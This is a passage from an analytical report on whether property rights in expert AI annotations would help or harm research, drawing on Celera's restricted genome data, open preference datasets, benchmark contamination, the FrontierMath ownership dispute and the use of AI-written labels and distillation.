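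| A diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points | 23% |

The unadjusted gap probably exaggerates the harm. Part of the public project had concentrated on genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Scientists had published fewer papers on them before 2001. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, more than half of the gap in papers disappeared. Also adjusting for each gene's position in the genome narrowed the gaps slightly.

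Williams sums up the effect as a fall of 20 to 30%, though the adjusted figures in the table run from 15% to 35%. She also calculates from the unadjusted gaps that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if they had matched the others. The adjusted gaps imply about 550 more papers and 24 more tests.

### What happened when the genes became free

The adjusted figures could still be biased if scientists knew something about a gene's promise that wasn't in earlier papers. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time. A gene's appeal to scientists changes little from one year to the next, so a change in research when the restriction ends is better evidence that the restriction affected research.

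While only Celera had a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it. The average for all genes was 0.24 papers a year. The catalogue was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to list any link between the gene and a trait. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed at about the new level. If researchers had simply been holding back finished papers, the number would have risen briefly and then dropped.

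But a newly sequenced gene might attract more research after a year or two, whoever sequenced it. Williams's third comparison therefore covers only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene didn't predict which year it became free, so the two groups should have been about equally promising.

The two groups started level in 2001. Papers on the first group rose in 2002 and papers on the second in 2003, after which both attracted similar amounts of new research. However, genes in the second group were still less likely to have a known link to a trait several years later, and the difference was statistically significant in 2007 and 2008. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction putting research permanently a year behind, but the sample of 1,682 genes is too small to measure the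 delay precisely.

### Why free access didn't prevent the loss

Academic research fell even though academics could use the data for free. Some may have been put off by the ban on redistribution; one scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether it meant she couldn't share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to turn their research into a product, which would have required a licence.

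Companies had a different problem, which was when to negotiate a licence. Suppose Pfizer had an idea for a test based on one of Celera's genes. If it negotiated before doing the research, it would have to reveal the idea to Celera, which might develop the test itself. If it waited until the test was ready, Celera could demand a high fee, knowing that Pfizer had already paid for the research. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, companies agreed only 23% of licences before the research began.

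Free release removes these obstacles as well as the fee, because users and owners no longer have to find each other and negotiate, as Eisenberg points out in *Genomics in the public domain* (2000). The university with $20,000 would therefore need a licence to the graded medical answers that is both cheap and clear enough for a researcher to follow without asking a lawyer.

The 20 to 30% fall may not apply to genetic research as a whole, because a scientist who avoided Celera's genes may have studied a free one instead. In that case, the loss is the difference in value between the two projects, which could be small or large.

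### Why gene patents had no similar effect

Patents on genes appear to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in US patent applications with later research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have hidden any harm. Instead, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found that gene patents had no substantial effect on later work, on average.

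The two results are compatible because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. A patent applicant has to describe the invention, and the patent office publishes the description. The public project had also put the sequences online. A scientist could therefore read a patented sequence, share it with students and combine it with other data without accepting anybody's terms. The owner could still sue over some uses, but Maxson Jones and colleagues note that an early patent on gene fragments caused little controversy, probably because owners didn't enforce such patents against researchers.

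Scientists had to accept a contract even to look at Celera's data. The data weren't secret, so publication alone can't explain the difference. The ban on redistribution, the download limit and the uncertainty about what was allowed probably mattered too.

An average can also hide harmful exceptions. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other laboratories from offering tests for them.

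This suggests that a property right in expert annotations would do less harm if owners published their data. A vendor could put its rubrics online, let universities use them and sue only AI labs that trained on them without paying. But neither copyright nor Europe's database right requires publication. A legislature could protect only published annotations, much as patent law requires disclosure in return for protection. Many labs would then keep their annotations secret, but vendors that produce data before finding a buyer might publish theirs to gain protection.

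### Would Celera have sequenced the genes anyway?

Williams didn't estimate whether Celera would have existed without the prospect of selling access. It probably wouldn't have. Celera planned to earn money from subscriptions, licences, its own research and patents, and it is hard to see why anyone would have invested $300m without some way to exclude people who didn't pay.

That supports the idea that exclusion can increase supply, but it is weaker support for a property right. Celera attracted subscribers with contracts and a lead of about two years. It also used the public project's free sequences, and critics argued that it could never have finished in three years without them, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*.

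Another company, the drug maker Merck, paid for gene data to give them away. In 1994 it feared that broad patents on gene fragments would force it to get permission from many owners for a single project, so it funded a university laboratory to sequence fragments and release them within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck could afford this because it expected to make its money from drugs.

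Celera's largest contribution may have been to speed up the public project. Within months of Venter's announcement, the project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Mark Guyer, one of its American administrators, said that "it would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement" (Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA*). *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002), a study of how officials ran the project, also concludes that private competition sped it up.

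Some of the acceleration would have happened without Celera. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reported that Robert Waterston, who headed one of the largest public laboratories, attributed it to both Celera and better sequencing machines. Before they knew about Celera, Sulston and his colleagues had asked the Wellcome Trust to pay for doubling their output. The Trust's governors agreed five days after the news about Celera broke. Sulston had told them that the new company made a strong public effort crucial, so the announcement may have helped his case.

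Scientists published about 6,800 papers a year on all the genes in Williams's data, or about 570 a month, so the 550 papers lost according to her adjusted estimate equal about a month of research on the whole genome. If Celera brought all that research forward by more than a month, it may have led to more papers than its restrictions prevented. This rough calculation favours Celera, because many of the papers concerned genes that were already public in 1998.

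Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead. If the US Congress had agreed and cut the project's funding, perhaps nobody would have re-sequenced Celera's genes in 2002 and 2003, and the restrictions could have lasted much longer.

Williams suggests that, once Celera had entered the field, paying it a lump sum might have worked better than letting it restrict the data. A government could have bought Celera's rights and released the gene sequences at once. It would have been difficult to set a price high enough to attract similar firms in the future.

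### From genes to expert annotations

A gene has one correct sequence, so the public project's copy could fully replace Celera's. New labels from other physicians only approximate the originals, but AI labs that can pay for them should still be harmed less than outsiders were in Celera's case. Researchers who can't pay, or who need the original labels, could be harmed more. Celera's restrictions ended within two years because the public project was already sequencing the same genes. No comparable project is remaking the annotations that AI labs keep private.

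Genes also have many uses that their first owner can't foresee, from papers on rare diseases to tests and drugs. Most preference labels are useful only for training or testing models, so restricting them would block fewer projects. A rubric for recognising dangerous medical advice is more like a gene, since regulators, hospitals and rival developers could all find different uses for it.

Annotations become outdated, so each year of restriction harms outsiders more than it would with gene sequences. Celera's sequences were as accurate in 2003 as in 2001, and new research on those genes recovered once the sequences were freely available, but releasing a two-year-old question written to stump models might help almost nobody. A vendor may also not need a long-lasting right, because it can charge for early access, as Celera did.

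Williams compared restricted genes with free ones, so the 20 to 30% loss is most relevant to annotations that somebody would otherwise have given away. If a right led a vendor to make a file that wouldn't otherwise exist, any use of it would be a gain, even if restrictions cut that use by 30% compared with free release. If a lab would have commissioned the file anyway and kept it secret, outsiders would have had no access to lose.

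## Preference data and graded tests that are given away

The public genome project paid for its data and let anyone use them. Some AI companies, universities and volunteers do the same with preference labels and rubrics. They could have kept these files secret, so their reasons for publishing them help show what a new property right would add and what it might put at risk.

### Five open releases

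| Release | Who paid | Who judged | Size | Licence | A later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless comparisons (2022) | Anthropic | Paid crowdworkers | About 169,000 comparisons | MIT | Trying out new training methods |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | The nonprofit LAION and its supporters | More than 13,500 volunteers | About 161,000 messages and 461,000 ratings | Apache 2.0 | Training the Guanaco chatbots |
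| PRISM (2024) | Research grants, including one from Meta | 1,500 paid participants born in many different countries | 8,011 conversations | CC BY for people's text, non-commercial for models' answers | Research on personalised reward models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Nvidia | Over 6,400 paid annotators, some of them specialists | 40,476 comparisons | CC BY | Training reward models |
| HealthBench (2025) | OpenAI | 262 physicians | 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria | MIT | Training and testing medical models |

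All five licences allow free copying. MIT, Apache and CC BY also allow commercial use, as long as the user keeps the licence notice or credits the source.

For Anthropic's collection, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the part on harmful behaviour, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse reply. Researchers still use these comparisons. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divided 600 of them among five separate learners and kept only the last 300 characters of each text. Old data are good enough for testing a training method, though few developers would build a leading chatbot on them.

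Wang and colleagues rate both the Anthropic and OpenAssistant data as low-quality, because the replies came from weak models or the projects did little to check the judges' work. Later releases were better. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors, their best standard reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4%, compared with 77.3% for the best one they trained on earlier open data.

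Much of this material doesn't come from experts. PRISM's participants were ordinary users, chosen so that researchers could study how people from different backgrounds disagree. In HelpSteer3-Preference, about 22,000 of the comparisons came from annotators who needed a relevant degree, experience in software engineering or fluency in a particular language. HealthBench is the only one of the five that relied entirely on members of one profession. They had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

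OpenAI has also kept a lot of physicians' work private. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria. Reviewed responses can't be compared one-to-one with HealthBench conversations, but the public share of this work is clearly small.

That small share has still been very useful to others. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations to train models and the other 1,000 to test them. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained on conversations outside the hardest subset, and *RubricsTree* (2026) used a subset built around criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. Lyu and colleagues used HealthBench to test whether their own physicians' corrections to rubrics were useful. None of these teams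 needed to negotiate with OpenAI, and few academic groups could have hired 262 physicians.

Researchers can also use open data to study questions that its producers weren't asking. MultiPref (2024) has 10,461 comparisons, each with two judgments from people with relevant graduate degrees and two from crowdworkers. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) used these data to study how a reward model can learn the strength of a preference from limited data.

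Two releases from 2026 show how varied the open supply has become. OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' own work, such as writing notes and looking up research. Physicians wrote the conversations and settled disagreements about them in several stages, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes the other release, which combines 44 data sets of judgments, such as whether moderators removed a joke or a software project accepted a programmer's changes. People had made most of these judgments for other reasons.

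### Why they pay for data and then publish them

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models. If free preference data lead more companies to train their own models, Nvidia can sell more chips, so it can profit from HelpSteer3-Preference without charging for it. Merck had a similar reason to fund gene sequences that were given away.

A public test can help OpenAI advertise the models it sells. It released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which scored 59.0 on the new test. Physicians scored 43.7 and the best model from another company scored 47.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Such a claim is more convincing when the test is public, because competitors can check it. But OpenAI chose the examples, so its product may have had an advantage that rerunning the test wouldn't reveal.

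Companies can have these commercial motives and also want to spread safety standards. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health team, wrote that the original HealthBench was meant to "shape shared standards and incentivize models that benefit humanity". A test can only shape shared standards if other companies use it, so charging them for access would work against that aim.

Grants covered the PRISM researchers' costs, and academics build their reputations by publishing work that others cite. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and rated one another's messages because they wanted a chatbot that no company controlled.

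Most of these motives would remain under a new property right. Nvidia and OpenAI could give everyone permission to use their data and would gain as much from publishing it as they do now. Academics would still want citations. The right would reduce open release mainly among producers who are undecided, because it would make selling the data more attractive.

Property rights could reduce the amount of data given away, most likely at universities. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for American universities to own inventions made with federal money, and many set up offices to patent and license them. If universities owned annotations in the same way, those offices might ask researchers to sell data they would otherwise have published. A public funder could prevent this by making open release a condition of the grant.

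Volunteers might contribute less if they feared that the organiser would later claim the property right and charge for their work. But a right could also protect them. A "share-alike" licence lets anyone use a work if they release their own version on the same terms. Under American law, a licence's conditions have little force over material without copyright, such as bare preference labels. Someone who took only the labels from HelpSteer3-Preference could probably ignore the requirement to credit Nvidia. A new right would make such conditions easier to enforce, as unfair-competition law did for DataTang's open licence in China.

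### Getting permission for every layer

Nvidia had to deal with several sets of rights before it could publish HelpSteer3-Preference. It took users' questions from two collections with open licences. It generated answers with 17 models whose terms allowed commercial use, and signed a contract with the French company Mistral to release the answers from two of them. Some of the conversations had been with ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from other models. The data vendors also got the annotators' consent to use their work in training.

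A new right in annotations would add another layer of rights. Its effect would depend heavily on whether producers had to claim it or got it automatically, as they do with copyright. An automatic right would restrict every judgment by default, even if the person who made it didn't want to stop anyone from using it.

This could create a lot of work for a university that wanted to use all 44 data sets in the creative collection. If its lawyer charged $200 an hour and spent five hours on each one, finding the owner and checking the terms, the university would pay $44,000 before any licence fees. That is more than twice the $20,000 budget in the earlier example.

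Property rights would make moderators' decisions and Reddit votes harder to reuse without leading anyone to make more of them. Moderators remove bad jokes to keep a forum readable, and they would do so without owning their decisions. Reddit users would also vote without owning their votes, which Stanford researchers turned into a widely used preference dataset. Like the racing lists in the European case, these judgments exist because somebody needed them for another purpose.

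Producers who want to share could waive the right or release their data under an open licence. Users could then check the terms in minutes rather than hours. Version 4.0 of CC BY already covers copyright and "similar rights", including Europe's database right, so it might cover a new one too. It could be less clear whether older or shorter licences would.

But a producer can license only the rights it holds. If the law gave the new right to annotators, Nvidia's licence might not cover the judgments of the 6,400 people who worked for its vendors. They agreed to let their data be used for training, but that agreement couldn't have transferred a right that didn't exist yet. OpenAssistant's volunteers would be even harder to trace to ask for permission.

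A legislature could avoid most of these problems by protecting only new data whose producer claims the right in a notice or a public register. If producers forgot to claim it, or didn't care, their data would stay free. Those who wanted to sell their annotations would have to make the claim, which is little work compared with making a $3m data set.

### Why some tests have to stay secret

Publishing a test can make it useless. Suppose a chatbot gives safe advice in 60% of new cases involving drug interactions. A hospital gives it 500 test questions, but the developer has already trained it on 200 of them, and it has memorised the answers. Its score will be:

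(200 + 0.6 × 300) / 500 = 76%

The hospital would think the chatbot was much safer than it is. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect text from so many websites that they may not notice a test in it. Some test makers add a "canary", a unique string of characters that developers can use to find the test and filter it out, but this only works if developers look for the string and every copy of the test includes it.

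Developers worry about contamination too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI explains that the model might have been exposed to old software vulnerabilities used in security tests, so it built another test from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that contamination makes data rival in practice, since one developer's training on a test can leave it less valuable for everyone else. This reason for exclusion is unrelated to paying the producer. Even a charity that had paid the physicians in full would still need to keep some of their questions secret. A tester has to keep the answers from every lab, including the one that paid for the test, whereas a vendor wants to keep out only the labs that don't pay.

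A property right could let an owner publish a test and sue any lab that trained on it. But the owner would have to detect the training, and winning the case wouldn't make the test useful again. Keeping the answers secret or writing new questions would usually work better.

HealthBench has no such protection, so researchers who train on part of it have to set aside another part for testing. MetaRubric held out the hardest conversations, but other developers can still train on those. HealthBench may therefore contribute more as training data than as a test.

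Keeping test questions secret also makes testing harder. A tester has to send the questions to any model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer could keep a copy. For data security, the research institute Epoch AI ran one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on another company's servers. According to the institute's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, this caused so many errors that it scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from the test's easier tiers instead of all 290.

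### FrontierMath and the lab that owned the test

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for most of the work.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see all the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't share the problems and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

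Many of the mathematicians didn't know this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test.

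The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the arrangement to wider attention. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the institute from revealing who was paying and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch AI later clarified that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work but hadn't done so consistently. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually about their concerns and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

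Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check this. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. It could run the test on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch AI to test their models.

Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI may have given its model more computing time or better tools, and it had used a different set of problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the test. But because OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions, many people stopped trusting a result that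 may have been honest.

To restore that trust, Epoch AI kept some of the solutions from OpenAI. In a harder set called Tier 4, it also kept back some of the problems themselves. If access to the answers had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the part that OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a model from early 2026:

| Part of the test | Solutions OpenAI could see | Solutions held back | Score on the visible part | Score on the held-back part |
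|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 20 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but with only 53 held-back problems, a gap of up to about 15 points could easily be chance. On Tier 4, the model did better on the held-back problems, as had an earlier OpenAI model, which solved five of the 28 problems visible to OpenAI and ten of the 20 held-back ones (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). The held-back problems may have been easier. A better check would be whether models from companies without access show the same pattern.

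A held-back set can therefore reveal serious cheating but not a small advantage. Detecting a difference of a few points would take several hundred problems, and each is expensive to write.

These scores are now history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Secrecy also seems to have helped errors survive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update a month later addressed errors in 42% of them by correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Outside mathematicians might have found some of these errors earlier if they could have read the problems. But few people could have checked such difficult work, and publishing it would have exposed the answers to every developer.

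FrontierMath probably wouldn't have reached its full size without OpenAI's money, but OpenAI may not have needed exclusive ownership to fund it. OpenAI later paid for Tier 4 even though Epoch AI withheld 20 of the problems, which suggests that complete access wasn't essential.

A new property right wouldn't have prevented the dispute, since OpenAI had already obtained ownership by contract. A law that automatically gave commissioned annotations to the buyer would make such arrangements more common. For a test, it would be better to give control to an organisation that doesn't build models. Undisclosed ownership can also reduce the supply of expert judgment, because specialists who feel misled may refuse to contribute again.

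### Paying for data that many people need

Public funding can pay for annotations that cost more than they are worth to buyers. In the earlier example, five labs would pay only $0.4m each for a $3m set of graded medical answers, leaving the vendor $1m short. A government that cared about the patients could add the missing $1m and require the vendor to let universities use the data. The vendor would know before starting that it could cover its costs.

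Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the Protein Data Bank as an example of a free resource that depends on public support. Scientists have used it for decades to share protein structures. They add that free data limit what commercial sellers can charge. This is good for users but could discourage a vendor from making something similar at its own risk, so public money does the most good where no vendor was likely to make the data.

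Public funding requires officials to choose what to pay for, and they may know less than the labs about which questions models get wrong. Grants can also take months to arrive, by which time a question written to stump models may be too easy.

A prize lets the funder see the work before paying for it. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI offered $500,000 for questions at the limits of human knowledge, to be used in a test called Humanity's Last Exam. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the final test has 2,500 questions. The organisers published these and kept others private to check for contamination.

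That is a lot of expert work for an amount Mercor pays its contractors in about three hours. But the contributors took the risk that a vendor or lab would normally bear. About 13,000 questions passed the first automatic check and went to human reviewers, so the prize money averaged only about $38 per question reviewed. A busy radiologist would be unlikely to work for that unless she also wanted the recognition.

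The rules of a prize also affect quality. To qualify, a question had to be one that leading AI models got wrong. Supplying a wrong answer was an easy way to meet this rule, because a model's correct answer would then be marked as an error. Reviewers didn't have to check an explanation fully if that would take more than about five minutes. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined. The organisers reviewed similar questions themselves and estimated about 18%. FutureHouse could check the questions within months of their release because they were public. A better prize would pay part of the money only after independent experts had confirmed the answer.

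Buying jointly would spread the cost among the labs that benefit. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2m. Even at the higher figure, five labs could have paid $400,000 each, and an independent organisation could have kept the answers from all of them. But each lab would rather let the other four pay, as with the $3m data set.

The organiser of a test can sell scores instead of the file, which a seller of training data can't do. A lab that doesn't pay gets no result and has nothing to copy. xAI, for example, paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model but got no control over the results, which Epoch AI was free to publish however bad they were. A tester that depends on such fees might still hesitate to upset a regular customer, so having many customers or some public money as well would help.

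Epoch AI has since combined a grant with fees. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced 14 unsolved mathematical problems with support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Anyone can read the problems, but labs pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and the fees help pay for more problems. Epoch AI promises to offer access on equal terms and never exclusively.

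Since nobody knew the answers, a developer couldn't train on them. The institute took this approach further in September 2026 with a public set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A computer can check a proof of any of them. Medical advice can't be tested this way, because deciding whether an answer about warfarin is safe depends on somebody's judgment. Tests that depend on judgment will still need experts to write the rubrics and an independent organisation to keep some of them secret.

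## Labels written by AI models

A developer that finds expert annotations too expensive can have an AI model write most of its labels. A property right that raised the price of those annotations could push more developers to do this. The right might also fail to stop a rival from learning the experts' judgments from a chatbot trained on them.

### How a model labels an answer

To get a preference label for the two answers about warfarin and ibuprofen without asking a physician:

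1. The developer writes a principle, such as "prefer the answer that better protects the patient from harm", or buys a rubric from a physician.
2. It gives a model, known as the judge, the question, both answers and the principle or rubric.
3. The judge replies that A is better.
4. The developer records that verdict as a preference label and trains a reward model on it, just as it would with a physician's choice.

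With a rubric, the developer can skip the reward model and let the chatbot learn directly from the judge's marks.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI judges nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics by turning each reference answer in medicine or science into 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

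Anthropic's researchers introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. A model chose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, though people still judged which answers were helpful. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model on people's preferences between summaries and another on a model's preferences, and human raters liked the two models' summaries about equally. These experiments are dated because the AI models that did the judging were far weaker than today's.

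### How closely models agree with experts

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares clinically trained experts, lay people and AI models as judges of chatbots' emotional support. Two experts scored the same 60 items for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The two AI judges' agreement with the experts' average score ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the lay raters' average.

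This result doesn't mean the models are better judges than the experts, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match than either expert's scores alone. Sixty items are also too few for precise figures.

Models also did better than crowd workers at classifying texts from 14 research papers, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Their average agreement with human coders was 0.33, against 0.20 for the crowd, on a measure similar to kappa. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 papers. Even 0.33 is low, but a developer that stopped buying expert labels would probably replace them with model labels rather than crowd labels.

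*TaP* (2025) checked preference labels on 300 samples. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and agreement between people and models reached 90%. This can happen without the model having better judgment than the people. If each annotator independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time, two annotators agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

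A developer that wants the usual answer can get it cheaply from an AI model that reproduces it. But a specialist is sometimes worth her fee because she notices something most people miss, and the model will miss it too.

### What happens to the trained model

Agreement with experts matters to a developer only if it leads to a better chatbot. *Autorubric* (2026) used expert criteria and an AI judge to train a small model. Experts had prepared about seven criteria for each of 402 requests. The model trained on four-fifths of the requests, with the judge marking its answers, and its average score on the other 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The real gain is probably smaller, because the researchers tested ten versions of the model on those 81 requests and reported the best.

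The judge cost about $12 in total, not including the cost of the experts' criteria. Training took 50 rounds. If each round covered 32 requests with eight answers per request, the judge marked 12,800 answers for about a tenth of a cent each.

Some developers use no expert criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) used models to write all the rubrics for 2,000 requests from ordinary chatbot users. Three chatbots trained on those rubrics improved on two general tests. But GPT-4.1 judged the tests, so the results show that one model's rubrics can raise scores from another model, not that a physician would trust the chatbots more.

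ClinAlign comes closer to showing what experts add. Physicians' corrections to its rubrics improved the trained model a little, but most of the improvement came from drafts that a model wrote using the physicians' votes.

### Where developers still need experts

Models are weaker at writing specialist criteria than at applying them. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human-written ones for HealthBench and for research questions. The models captured some of the general intent but left out detailed clinical criteria. For the warfarin question, a model might write "mentions the main risks" where the physician wrote "names a sign of bleeding that needs a doctor". Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions helped, so expert rubrics can be useful for questions they weren't written for. The comparison may slightly understate the models' ability, since it partly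 measures shared wording and a good criterion can use different words.

Experts can also settle cases on which AI judges disagree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared 100 pairs of grammar corrections. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it 77.4% of the time if all three AI judges had agreed, but only 57.9% if they had split two to one, little better than the 50% expected from chance. The researchers discarded the pairs on which the judges split. A developer of a medical chatbot might do better to send such pairs to a physician, since they are often the hard cases.

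The third job is checking the AI judge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), 91.7% of preferences between legal answers kept the same direction when other AI judges labeled the answers, and 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge made little difference, but lawyers might still disagree with the labels, because models that learned from similar text can all make the same mistake.

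A random sample of expert labels can reveal such mistakes. If a judge matches experts on 80% of 500 cases, its true agreement rate is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%. Checking another 9,500 cases would narrow the range, but few developers would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to do so.

### If expert labels cost more

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, offered its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, $50 buys 12 minutes, perhaps enough for one difficult comparison. Suppose a model label costs $0.10, including the developer's own overheads, and a new right raises the price of an expert label from $50 to $60:

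| What the developer buys | Expert labels at $50 | Expert labels at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 expert labels | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 500 expert labels and 9,500 model labels | $25,950 | $30,950 |
| Saving from using the model | $474,050 | $569,050 |

A developer that expects the all-expert set to be worth $520,000 more than the mixed one will buy 10,000 expert labels at $50 each. At $60, it will switch to the mixed set, which cuts the number of expert labels by 95% and spending on them from $500,000 to $30,000. A property right that raised the price from $50 to $60 would therefore reduce both the number of expert labels produced for this developer and the money experts earn from it.

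A developer already using the mixed set would react much less. Its bill would rise by $5,000, and it needs the 500 expert labels to check whether the other 9,500 are any good. It might cut the 500 to 400, but it would be foolish to cut them to zero. The right would therefore reduce demand for expert work most on routine labels that a model can imitate, and least on criteria, disputed cases and checks.

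The price might not rise at all. Labs usually get every right in the annotations they commission, so a new right would give the vendor little reason to charge more.

A property right could even lower the price to each lab by letting a vendor sell one file to several of them. But the option of using model-written labels still limits what the vendor can charge. In the earlier example, five labs would each gain $1m from a $3m file of expert-graded medical answers. Suppose a mostly model-written file, costing $50,000, would give each lab $0.7m of that benefit. Each lab would then be $0.65m ahead without the expert file, so it would pay at most $0.35m for it. The five labs would pay at most $1.75m in total, so the vendor couldn't cover its $3m cost even if nobody copied the file.

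Cheap model labels can also bring in new customers for experts. A hospital with $30,000 to spend can't buy 10,000 expert labels, but it can buy 500 and have a model write the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how developers' purchases respond to the price of expert labels. Revenue at Mercor, the largest known vendor of expert work, kept growing quickly in 2026 while AI judges improved, so AI substitutes haven't yet reduced total spending on experts enough to shrink the company.

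The model-written part of a mixed set would also be hard to own. It has no human author for copyright purposes, and $950 of computing is a small investment even by the standards of European courts. Someone who copied the whole set might safely keep the 9,500 model labels if they deleted the 500 expert labels.

### Learning the judgments from a finished chatbot

If a lab trains a chatbot on physicians' rankings, a rival may not need a copy of them. It can train its own model on the chatbot's answers and pick up much of what the physicians taught the chatbot. Developers call this distillation, and they routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Some also use it on competitors' models. During his court case against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this to one another (Sokhansanj 2026,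 *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of what their models write, but restrict its use in training competing models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using the service to train competing models without Anthropic's approval. Customers may train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, according to its *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model*. Anthropic's reasons for the restriction are that a competitor would be using Anthropic's investment against it, and that the new model might lack Anthropic's safety measures.

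Vincent (2025), in *AI Labs Should Open Source Data Protection Technologies*, sees a "massive tension" between owning a model's output and being barred from using it to compete. He asks at what point the ban would apply to a group of friends who spend a year writing code with a chatbot's help and then train a small community model on it. A start-up that wants cheap labels for a medical chatbot faces the same uncertainty. It can avoid the problem by using its own model as the judge, or one whose licence allows this, but that model may be a weaker judge.

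In 2026 the companies complained that competitors were ignoring these terms:

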